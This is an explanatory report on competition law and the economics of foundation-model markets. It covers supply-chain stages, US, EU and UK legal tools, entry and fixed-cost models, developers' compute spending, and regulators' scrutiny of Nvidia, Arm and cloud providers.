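# Antitrust oversight of foundation-model markets: concentration, monitoring and safety

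## What is a foundation-model market, and what can a competition authority do in one?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once, at high cost, and that many firms then adapt to their own uses. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which other companies use to build products such as chatbots and tools that write software or check contracts. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers usually sell access to their frontier models as a service and keep the trained parameters to themselves. Some developers instead publish the parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run and alter.

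Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, protects rivalry between firms. Public bodies called competition authorities enforce it. They include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department in the US, the European Commission in the EU, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in the UK. All four have taken an interest in foundation models and related markets, because a developer depends on the firms that supply its computing capacity and those that control access to its customers.

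### One request, from application to chip

Suppose a lawyer pastes a 3,000-word lease into a contract-review application and asks for a summary. The application sends the text to a model through an API, an interface that other firms pay to use so their software can send requests to the model. Software at the other end splits the text into tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word, so the lease becomes roughly 4,000 tokens. In a step called inference, the model runs on specialised chips in a data centre and generates the summary one token at a time. The API returns the summary to the application, which shows it to the lawyer.

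Money moves down the same chain, but the basis for payment changes at each stage. The lawyer's firm typically pays the application's maker a monthly subscription, so it can leave the next month. The application's maker pays the model developer by the token for the text it sends and receives. Unless the developer owns its data centres, it pays a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud for compute, the capacity to train and run models. The cloud provider has already committed its money for years by buying its chips outright, in most cases from Nvidia, which pays manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them.

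Cloud providers also run marketplaces for models, where the customer deals with the cloud provider and may never have an account with the developer. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024) described three: Amazon's Bedrock, which offered models from Meta, Anthropic and others alongside Amazon's own; Google's Vertex AI; and Microsoft's Azure, then the only platform besides OpenAI's own to offer OpenAI's models. With an open-weight model, the application's maker can rent chips and run the model itself, and the developer may earn nothing from the request.

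The lawyer's request doesn't show two inputs that the developer needed earlier: data to train on, some of it licensed from publishers and online forums, and the small pool of people who know how to build such models. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an economic body of mostly rich countries, lists five stages: data, chips, cloud infrastructure, foundation models and applications.

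One firm can operate at several stages of the chain. In April 2024 the CMA examined where five large technology companies operated in the chain and found that all five were developing foundation models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supplied compute, Google and Microsoft ran search engines, and Apple and Google controlled the main mobile systems. If the lawyer had used an assistant built into Google's office software, one company could have supplied the application, the model, the cloud and the chip.

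### Five terms

**Market power** is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. A model developer has it if it can raise its price per token without losing so many customers that the increase is unprofitable. The OECD estimates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, which suggests that no developer has had much market power. But that figure covers only one stage of the supply chain, and a firm can hold market power over chips while models get cheaper. The figure also measures the price per token, and a customer's total bill can rise even as that price falls, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task.

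**Contestability** is how easily a new or smaller firm can challenge the leaders. A market with few suppliers can still be contestable. By the OECD's count, the number of developers whose models give the best performance available at some price grew from two to eight in three years, and developers tended to stay in that group for only a few months.

A market **tips** when it moves to one dominant supplier and stays there. Web search is the usual precedent. The market for AI assistants could also tip if an assistant improved with each user's data, because the leader would then attract more users, gather more data and pull further ahead. The CMA expected tipping where data brings high returns to scale, services are highly personalised, or network effects operate (a service gains value as more people use it). It accepted that some AI products may have none of these features.

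**Vertical integration** means that one firm operates at several stages of supply. Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, announced in September 2026, is a current example. Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download open-weight models, so a chip designer would own a main channel for distributing models that can also run on its competitors' chips.

Integration often lowers costs, but it worries authorities mainly because it can lead to **foreclosure**, the denial to rivals of the inputs or customers they need to compete. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law*, an introduction for members of the US Congress, describes foreclosure as including both refusing to deal with rivals and raising their costs. A cloud provider with its own model could therefore foreclose a rival developer by offering it fewer chips, delivering them later and charging more.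 The CMA thought a provider might do this to protect its own model or a partner's, or to protect a neighbouring business, such as search or office software, that a strong independent model could disrupt. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the Hugging Face deal could lock developers into Nvidia's hardware and its proprietary software, CUDA. Nvidia says that Hugging Face's site will continue to support a range of chip and cloud suppliers.

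### The legal tools

The main laws line up fairly well across the three jurisdictions. TFEU stands for the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

| Tool | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on anticompetitive agreements | Sherman Act, section 1 | Article 101 TFEU | Competition Act 1998, Chapter I |
| Ban on monopolisation or abuse of dominance | Sherman Act, section 2 | Article 102 TFEU | Competition Act 1998, Chapter II |
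| Merger control | Clayton Act, section 7 | EU Merger Regulation | Enterprise Act 2002 |
| Market studies | FTC Act, section 6(b) | Sector inquiries | Enterprise Act 2002 |
| Rules imposed in advance on designated firms | No federal counterpart | Digital Markets Act | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |

*Agreements between firms.* Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban even an ordinary business partnership, but the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, as an FTC guide explains. A few kinds of agreement, above all price fixing, are almost always illegal. Article 101 instead combines a broad ban with an exemption for agreements whose benefits reach consumers and which meet some further conditions. Two developers that fixed a common price per token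 would break both laws. Whether they could agree to delay a model they both thought dangerous is a much harder question, discussed in a later section.

Competition authorities in the US and the EU can act against a powerful firm's conduct, but being large is not in itself unlawful. According to the FTC's summary of section 2 of the Sherman Act, a company may lawfully hold a monopoly and charge high prices, and breaks the law only if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unreasonable methods. As the FTC describes it, US courts therefore first ask whether the firm has monopoly power in some market, which means finding out what customers would buy instead if the price went up. If it does, they ask whether it gained or kept that position through something other than a better product, superior management or historical accident.

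That opening step is also why "the foundation-model market" is only shorthand. A bank that wants help with coding might choose among half a dozen models, while a hospital that cannot let patient records leave its own servers might consider only open-weight ones. An authority could therefore define several markets, and a firm might dominate one of them but have only a small share of another.

EU law starts from a similar position. The European Commission (2021) tells businesses that dominance "is not in itself illegal" and that a firm with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to be dominant. Officials also look at how easily others can enter, how much bargaining power buyers have, and whether the firm operates at several levels of the supply chain. A dominant firm has a special responsibility not to distort competition, and Article 102, unlike section 2, lists unfair prices among the possible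 abuses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), issued in September, give new guidance on conduct that shuts rivals out. A developer that won 80% of customers with a better model would not have broken US or EU competition law by doing so. If it then used that position to make cloud providers refuse its rivals, authorities would have grounds for a case against it.

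Authorities review mergers before any harm occurs. The US test is whether the effect of a deal "may be substantially to lessen competition", and companies planning large deals must notify the government in advance, as the FTC explains. The weakness for AI is that some deals may not qualify for review. EU review normally requires at least two of the firms to have turnover above €250 million, and Bologa puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million. Authorities can also study a market without accusing any firm of wrongdoing, and in some cases can order firms to hand over information for the study.

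*Rules set in advance.* Antitrust cases are slow. The Commission opened its investigation of Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined the company in 2017, and the last appeal ended in 2024. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to avoid such delays. It imposes duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without waiting for proof of abuse. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) sets out the thresholds. A company must have either €7.5 billion in annual turnover for three years running or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year. Its service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its position must have lasted three years. Gatekeepers that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

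The thresholds suit consumer services better than infrastructure. Cloud providers sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count, and for years none of them qualified. The Commission instead used a market investigation into whether customers depend on a service and can leave it. AWS and Azure became the first cloud gatekeepers on 8 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026), and have six months to comply. Kirkwood expects the two most important duties to be letting customers switch between the software services they reach through the cloud and giving them continuous access to their data in a portable form. A separate inquiry into whether the DMA suits cloud computing is still open. The DMA as adopted in 2022 does not list foundation models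 among the services it covers, so for now it affects them mainly through the clouds, search engines and operating systems around them.

Under the UK regime, in force since January 2025, the CMA investigates a digital activity, decides whether a firm has "strategic market status" in it, and then writes requirements for that firm rather than applying a fixed list of duties. Under both systems, a firm's size helps to trigger obligations but still isn't an offence.

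### Why authorities moved early

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By May 2023, the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, had warned in the *New York Times* of threats to fair competition from AI, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the CMA had opened a review of foundation models. This was unusually fast for bodies that generally wait for complaints, and they acted early mainly because they regretted their slow response to the large digital platforms. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, a speech from April 2024, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that authorities could "almost certainly" have responded to those platforms faster.

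Three months later, the heads of the four authorities made the same point in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that they were "learning from our experience with digital markets" and meant to act before harms became entrenched or irreversible. They feared that a few companies would control the chips, compute, data and expertise that developers need; that firms already powerful in digital markets would extend their power into AI, especially through their control of distribution; and that partnerships and investments would let those firms absorb or steer potential challengers.

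The four officials set out principles to address these risks. Fair dealing means firms with market power should not use tactics that exclude others. Interoperability means AI products and their inputs should work with one another. Choice means customers should have real alternatives and not be locked in, and the officials said they would look for investments that escape merger review but give an incumbent undue influence over a newcomer.

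None of this created new law. Each authority kept its own powers and made its own decisions, and the CMA (2024) noted that signing did not alter its merger reviews of AI partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. By the end of January 2025, three of the four signatories had left their posts. US authorities remain concerned under a different administration, and are making inquiries about the Hugging Face deal and, reportedly, about the chip designer Arm.

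The argument for moving early is that a tipped market is very hard to reopen. Critics reply that scrutiny slows down a young industry. The OECD accepts that early action may hamper innovation and that late action may come after concentration has set in. The history of search and social media is good evidence of the harm delay can do, but weaker evidence that foundation models will go the same way. Turnover among leading developers since 2023 suggests that the market for the models themselves has not tipped. Early study was therefore clearly justified despite its modest drawbacks, but early prohibitions need evidence about the particular stage of the chain they would affect.

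### What competition law leaves out

Competition authorities do not assess whether a model is dangerous. The CMA lists safety among the subjects not directly within its remit, and Cardell said the same of safety and security in her speech. Other laws deal with harm. For example, in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which is separate from the DMA. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of its search function and submit to independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The FTC, the Justice Department and the CMA also enforce consumer protection law, which they can use against a firm that deceives customers about a product.

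Safety can still enter a competition case when a firm cites it to justify its conduct. For example, a developer that refuses to connect its model to a rival's product may say that the connection would be insecure. US courts look for a legitimate business justification, and Vestager and colleagues promised to closely scrutinize any claim that interoperability must come at the expense of privacy or security. The authority then has to judge whether the firm's reason is genuine, which takes technical knowledge it may not have.

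Safety can also count as part of quality. If customers want reliable models, rivalry gives developers a reason to supply them, and the CMA expects healthy competition to encourage work on safety and accuracy. This incentive is limited because models often harm people other than the customers who pay for them. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack may consider a model with weak safeguards the better product. Under the ordinary tests, an authority could prosecute careful developers for agreeing to withhold a model. It could also clear a merger between developers that neglect safety if enough rivals remained.

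## Why might only a few firms be able to supply the best models?

The number of firms a market can support depends partly on costs, and the developer of a frontier model must spend an enormous sum before it serves any customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that this upfront cost pushes the market for the best models towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply every customer more cheaply than two or more could. They have since softened that conclusion, but their argument about upfront costs remains the standard starting point.

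### From high fixed costs to few suppliers

Vipra and Korinek distinguished three kinds of cost. Pre-training, which produces the foundation model, is a fixed cost that the developer pays once, whether the model serves one customer or a hundred million. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each use. Answering each request then adds a small cost. They cited a press estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million.

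High fixed costs and low costs per use create economies of scale, meaning that the average cost of a unit falls as output rises. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of supplying one more unit and q the number of units sold, average cost is F/q + c. For example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 per unit to run, where a unit might be a large batch of tokens. A developer that sells 500 million units has an average cost of $2 + $2 = $4, while one that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $0.50 + $2 = $2.50. At a price of $3, the larger developer would make a profit and the smaller one would lose $1 on every unit.

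Duplication also raises costs for society. Four developers that each sell 500 million units spend a total of $8 billion, while a single developer could supply the same 2 billion units for $5 billion. Vipra and Korinek accepted in a footnote that a single producer would be most efficient on cost alone, but it would also have substantial market power.

Economies of scope also favor concentration. The same model can plan a holiday, edit an article and find errors in code, so its developer can recover the fixed cost from many industries. A firm that trained a model of equal quality only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from lawyers. Shortages of chips, data and staff make it even harder for new firms to enter.

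Vipra and Korinek predicted that only a few firms would supply the most advanced models but that competition in weaker models would be intense, because developers can train those on cheaper and more plentiful hardware.

Korinek and Vipra's tone changed with the market. When they wrote the first version, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. The abstract of the following spring's draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), refers to a "tendency towards concentration" and no longer mentions natural monopoly. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Voters would prefer the top model's answer to the runner-up's only about 55% of the time. That month's revision, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), therefore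 describes fierce competition and says that concentration may increase later. The journal *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025.

Korinek and Vipra still held that rising investment requirements shrink the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. They thought this contributed to the 2024 deals, resembling takeovers, that the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai made with Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively. But the market was also growing, and they could not tell whether investment requirements or expected profits would grow faster.

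### How many firms can a market hold?

A textbook model of entry makes the relationship between costs and demand precise. In it, identical firms each decide how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. Demand follows P = a − bQ, where Q is total output, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how much the price falls for each extra unit. Each firm pays F to enter and c for each unit it supplies.

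With n firms in the market, each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units and makes a profit of (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) − F. Firms keep entering until that profit reaches zero, which happens at

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1.

If F is still $1 billion and c is still $2, a is $8, and the price falls by $1 for every extra billion units, then (a − c)²/(bF) is 36, its square root is 6, and five firms survive. Each sells 1 billion units at $3, and the margin of $1 per unit exactly covers the $1 billion. If a sixth firm entered, each of the six would lose about $265 million.

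| Change from the starting point | Firms that survive | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $3.00 |
| Fixed cost quadruples | 2 | $4.00 |
| Fixed cost and demand both quadruple | 5 | $3.00 |
| Only demand quadruples | 11 | $2.50 |

Quadrupling demand here means having four times as many customers with the same tastes, which cuts b to a quarter. The number of firms the market can support depends on fixed cost relative to market size, so a model that costs $10 billion doesn't prove that a monopoly is coming if the market has grown tenfold too. Four times the demand makes room for only about twice as many firms, because extra rivals reduce margins and each firm then needs more sales to recover its fixed cost.

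The model assumes that firms commit to quantities, which roughly fits developers that must reserve computing capacity in advance. If firms sold identical products and competed only on price, the price would fall to the marginal cost c and no firm would recover its fixed cost F. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 came close to that, and noted reports that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Developers can survive such competition for a while on investors' money, but in the long run they need either differentiated products or fewer rivals.

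### Why a bigger market may not help

This section has so far treated F as set by technology, but developers choose much of what they spend. The economist John Sutton based a theory of market structure on this distinction in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, or set from outside. For example, anyone who wants to sell salt needs a plant of a certain size, and a larger market has room for more plants. Other sunk costs are endogenous, or chosen by the firm, such as spending on advertising or research that makes its product more attractive.

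When a market of the endogenous kind doubles in size, an improvement in quality costs the same to develop as before but can win twice as many customers. Every firm therefore has reason to spend more on improvements, and any firm that holds back loses customers to the others. Because spending rises along with the market, growth doesn't make room for new firms. Sutton found this pattern when he compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could have many suppliers where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, but a few firms held large shares in even the largest markets where firms advertised heavily.

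If the market quadruples in size, it has room for eleven firms when the fixed cost stays the same, but only five when rivals quadruple their spending too (see the last two rows of the table).

Frontier models fit Sutton's theory well. Researchers have found scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Korinek and Vipra point out that these laws make the result of extra spending more predictable, so it is easier to invest. But the theory applies only if the spending buys quality that customers notice, and if enough of them prefer the best model to a cheaper one that is good enough. A lawyer who wants leases summarised may soon stop caring about improvements, while a software company that wants whole programs written may keep paying for them for years.

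### What developers spend

The research group Epoch AI studied 45 frontier models and found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year. Growth has probably slowed since. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch's data up to July 2026, the most expensive run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did, so the cost has roughly doubled each year.

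These figures badly understate F because they cover only the final training run, not the research and development that precedes it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it paid for the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. An entrant that had to repeat all of this work would therefore need to spend roughly four to ten times the cost of the final run.

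Total spending on compute has risen faster than the cost of a single training run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These figures include spending on inference, which grows with sales, so not all of the increase is fixed cost.

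Revenue has grown too, and Anthropic's has grown faster than its compute spending. According to Epoch AI's figures, the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and had $4.5 billion in revenue, or about $1.50 of compute for each dollar earned. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and spent 58 cents of each dollar on compute and infrastructure.

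That improvement isn't steady. The figure was 48 cents a quarter earlier, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), and over the same three months an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. One reason was $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. Long contracts are also risky, because Anthropic must honour them even if demand falls short. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) puts the company's compute commitments at $895 billion.

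Smaller developers' accounts show what it means to spread research over fewer sales:

| Developer and period | Revenue | Research compute | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $0.91 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $2.68 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $6.78 |

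Young firms often spend ahead of their revenue, so part of the difference may disappear as MiniMax and Z.ai grow. But after adjusting for the shorter periods, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on research compute as either of them and still spent less relative to its revenue, as economies of scale would produce.

Korinek and Vipra described the cost per use as low, but the same accounts show that inference compute alone took 60% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. This also weakens the argument, because high running costs reduce the advantage of size. In the earlier example, raising c from $2 to $10 would reduce the gap between the smaller developer's average cost and the larger one's from 60% to 14%.

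On balance, the evidence supports Sutton's account more than a simple forecast of monopoly. The leading firms' spending has risen as their markets have grown, so few firms can match it, but revenue has grown fast enough to support more than one leader.

### Can a lead feed on itself?

Besides cost, user data could tip the market toward the leader if customers' conversations and ratings help to train the next model. Korinek and Vipra consider this loop real but secondary, since most gains in quality come from other sources. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader if the value of each extra batch of data falls quickly enough. Network effects are smaller still, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing when someone else signs up.

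AI that speeds up its owner's research could matter much more. A developer with a better in-house model can write code and run experiments faster, and so build the next model sooner. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra called this an intelligence feedback loop and cited Google's announcement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. The leader gets further ahead only if AI's usefulness grows at least as fast as the difficulty of making progress, and if rivals lack equally good AI help. Rivals might get that help by renting the leader's own released model. In the extreme case, a developer whose model improved itself without human input would outpace all its rivals and gain a monopoly.

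Evidence from 2026 is indirect and mixed. In May, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Epoch suggests that the companies' own use of AI may be one reason. If so, the leaders already get more out of each researcher and engineer than their rivals can. But revenue per employee also rises when demand for a product surges, whether or not AI helped build it.

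The lag between leading developers and their followers gives a more direct test, and it does not show the leaders pulling further ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. A strong research loop should have widened that gap. However, the test covers only a few months and misses any model that a developer uses internally but has not released. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant, if progress speeds up.

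A shortage of chips may limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Denain and Wu's figures show that most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, much of it experiments. When an experiment has to wait for chips, an AI that writes the code in seconds removes only part of the delay. AI could still help by choosing better experiments, but the developer that can pay for the most compute would keep much of its advantage.

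### What makes it easier to catch up

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Customers whose needs stay the same can soon buy from firms that were never near the frontier. Market power based on fixed costs is therefore most likely in tasks that only the newest models can do, and it lasts in each task only until cheaper models can do that task too.

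A follower can also train its model on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek considered this a minor threat because research had shown that such copies matched the original on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. Developers now take it more seriously. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign.

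Followers save money even without copying outputs, because they can learn from publications, rumours, or the mere fact that something is possible. They should then need fewer experiments and can put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction but Z.ai's 12.3% does not, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. If cheap imitation becomes normal, it will also change Sutton's logic, because a developer has less reason to keep raising its spending when rivals can copy the result within months.

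Open-weight models spare other firms the cost of pre-training. A cloud provider or start-up can download one, adapt it and compete on the price of running it. These models trail the leader by about four months, so the leader has only that long to charge a premium for a new ability before a free substitute arrives. The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

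Open-weight models are free for others to use, but someone still has to pay to train them. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. A developer without another business has less reason to do the same. Open-weight competition therefore depends on a few sponsors, which may decide to stop giving their models away.

Newcomers have also reached the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models. Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", which is a demanding condition. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which now rents some of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A newcomer that can afford the chips may find it more profitable to rent some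 of its capacity to the leaders than to use all of it to compete with them.

Most of these forces make it cheaper to follow the leaders closely, but few make it cheaper to overtake them. Vipra and Korinek predicted a market much like this in 2023, but they expected the followers to be much further behind.

### What market power would cost workers and buyers

In the entry model, a fall from five firms to two raised the price from $3 to $4. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, argue that market power in AI would do damage well beyond the firms that pay such prices. They model a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist and examine the effects on its wages, prices and range of products.

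In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a higher price for AI does not protect the workers it displaces, although economists usually expect expensive machines to give employers a reason to keep hiring people. Each firm either adopts AI or does without it, and an adopter does not rehire anyone when the fee rises slightly. Dismissed workers move into other parts of the economy and push wages down there. When the monopolist supplying AI raises its fee, adopters pass the cost on, so those workers also pay more for what they buy. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm": displaced workers may lose real income when cheap AI arrives and lose more when it becomes expensive.

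The monopolist can charge a usage fee or an access fee. A usage fee, such as a price per token, raises the cost of every unit that its customers produce. An access fee, such as an annual licence, costs a firm the same however little it uses AI, so fewer firms can afford to enter and consumers have fewer products to choose from. In the paper's formula, this loss of variety multiplies welfare by (f/(f + φ)) raised to the power α/(σ − 1), where f is a firm's other fixed cost, φ is the access fee, α is the share of household spending that goes to the sector, and σ measures how readily consumers swap one product for another. If the access fee equals f, half of household spending goes to the sector and σ is 3, the multiplier is 0.84. Households would lose 16% of their welfare through reduced variety, and AI would have to cut costs enough to offset that loss.

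A regulator that capped only one of the fees would achieve little, because the monopolist could raise the other until firms were barely willing to adopt. Firms' option to do without AI limits how much the monopolist can charge through the two fees combined. That option improves as adoption spreads, because a firm that keeps using human workers can hire them at the lower wages that adoption has caused.

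These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that both fees leave the country, which fits a state that imports all its AI but not one whose own firms earn the profits and spend them at home. The results also depend on what work is available in other industries. If those industries need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, a higher access fee may raise unskilled workers' money wages. Athey and Scott Morton call their models stylised and present them as a research agenda, so "double harm" is a possibility to test rather than a forecast.

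Lehr and Restrepo (2025) make a case for high prices in the short run. Using US data, they work out how an AI company that cared about society as well as profit should set its price. A company that valued overall welfare should charge close to the cost of supply, because the efficiency gains outweigh the distributional effects. A company that prioritised labour-market stability should at first charge even more than a profit-maximising firm would, especially if its AI may displace people on low incomes. The two papers can be reconciled, because a high price can protect workers while firms are still deciding whether to adopt AI, but protects them much less once firms have adopted it and the jobs have gone.

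Athey and Scott Morton also acknowledge that if the prospect of monopoly profit is the main reason to invest in frontier AI, authorities that hold prices down could slow the technology's development by removing too much of that profit. They suggest that open-weight models, new entrants and fast followers might restrain the leaders instead, and none of these requires a regulator to decide what price is fair.

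## Who controls the chips, computing capacity, data and staff that models need?

New entrants and fast followers can restrain the leading developers only if they can get the same inputs. A newcomer with $5 billion to spend must still buy chips or rent a data centre full of them, and some of the likely suppliers develop rival models. Control is tightest over chips and their components and looser over data and staff, though developers compete fiercely for both.

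### Chips and their software

The market shares that the OECD and others quote for AI chips and cloud services are from 2023, so they miss much of the growth in chips designed by cloud firms. Epoch AI has more recent figures for compute, measured in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the performance of an Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at just over 15 million in January, with Nvidia's chips providing more than half. Epoch AI counts only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), but they account for the large majority of capacity.

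Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, its software platform for programming its chips. Nvidia and its customers have spent almost two decades building libraries of ready-made routines on CUDA, which officially runs only on Nvidia hardware. A developer that moves to AMD's chips has to adapt its code, retune it for speed and check that training still gives the same results.

The work of leaving CUDA is largely a fixed cost, so it locks in small buyers more than large ones. If it costs $50 million, it adds $5,000 per chip for a firm buying 10,000 chips but only $50 for a firm buying a million. The largest cloud firms can therefore afford to switch, and even to design their own chips, long before a start-up or a university can.

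Research papers show that little has changed among smaller users. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts the chips that researchers cite. Nvidia still dominates, although citations of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year and those of Huawei's Ascend 910 from 137 to 213. Citations of Google's TPU chips fell by 7%.

Yet TPUs are the fastest-growing alternative in data centres. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) calls Google's programme the most mature of the cloud firms' own chip projects. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and ships them, delivered twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Third-quarter shipments came to about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute at the start of the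 year.

A developer that leaves Nvidia for TPUs may then depend on Google, which competes with it in models. Buying the chips directly would reduce that dependence. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), written in April, Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Huawei, China's leading designer, is much further behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes and estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, mainly because of US export controls. These controls have probably denied more chips to more developers than any company has, but antitrust law does not apply to them because they are government policy.

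Nvidia could disadvantage rivals in several ways. While chips are scarce, it could give priority to customers that buy nothing from AMD. It could also require chip buyers to take its networking equipment too. That would hurt Broadcom, whose latest switch chip entered volume production in March 2026, months before Tom's Hardware expected Nvidia's competing product in volume.

### Investigations of Nvidia and Arm

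China's State Administration for Market Regulation has gone further in public against Nvidia than other regulators have. In December 2024 it announced that it was investigating whether Nvidia had broken conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking firm. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law and said it would investigate further. Both announcements came during trade disputes with the US over chips, so they are weak evidence about harm to competition.

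France's competition authority confirmed in September 2023 that it had raided a company in the graphics-card sector, without naming it. Nvidia later disclosed that the authority had collected information about its business. In June 2024 the authority published a study of generative AI that listed dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software among its concerns. Days later Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authority was preparing charges against Nvidia.

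In the US, the evidence about Nvidia's conduct comes from the press. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the company and was looking at whether it penalised customers for using other firms' chips. Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena. The department's reported questions about Hugging Face concern a merger.

The evidence for the FTC's inquiry into Arm also comes from press reports. Arm licenses the designs behind many of the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips, including some of Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's. It has also been moving into chips of its own, which may give it a reason to treat licensees worse. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Qualcomm, a licensee and a courtroom opponent of Arm, had complained to authorities in the US, the EU and South Korea that Arm was restricting access to its technology. Arm denied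 this. Qualcomm's complaint may be right, but it doesn't show that any of the authorities agree.

### Memory and manufacturing

Nvidia, AMD and Google design competing chips, but all rely on TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed beside the processor so that data can be fetched quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in quantity.

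Demand for this memory can grow faster than the number of chips. An H100 uses five stacks, while the newest Broadcom packages that Tom's Hardware describes can hold up to twelve. A new memory or chip factory takes years to build, so manufacturers cannot respond to a surge in orders within one generation of models.

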